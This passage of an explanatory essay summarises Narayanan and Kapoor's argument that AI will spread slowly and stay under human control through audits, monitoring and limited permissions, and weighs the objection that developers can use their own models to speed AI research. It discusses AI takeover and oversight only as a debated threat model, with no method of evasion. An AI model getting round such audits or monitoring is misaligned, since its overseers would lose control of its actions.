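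Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, are less worried about agents taking over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades because organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, and that companies have good reason to use them because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. They want governments to prepare society to withstand failures rather than try to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations.

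The approvals in Dots and Naam's figures on messy work fit this account. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by how models performed on METR's open-ended tasks.

The strongest objection is that AI developers can use their own models at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Newsroom America describes a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research still has to get through hospitals, courts and offices before it changes much. That is plausible for a new drug, which needs years of trials, but less so for an agent that reaches its users as a software update.
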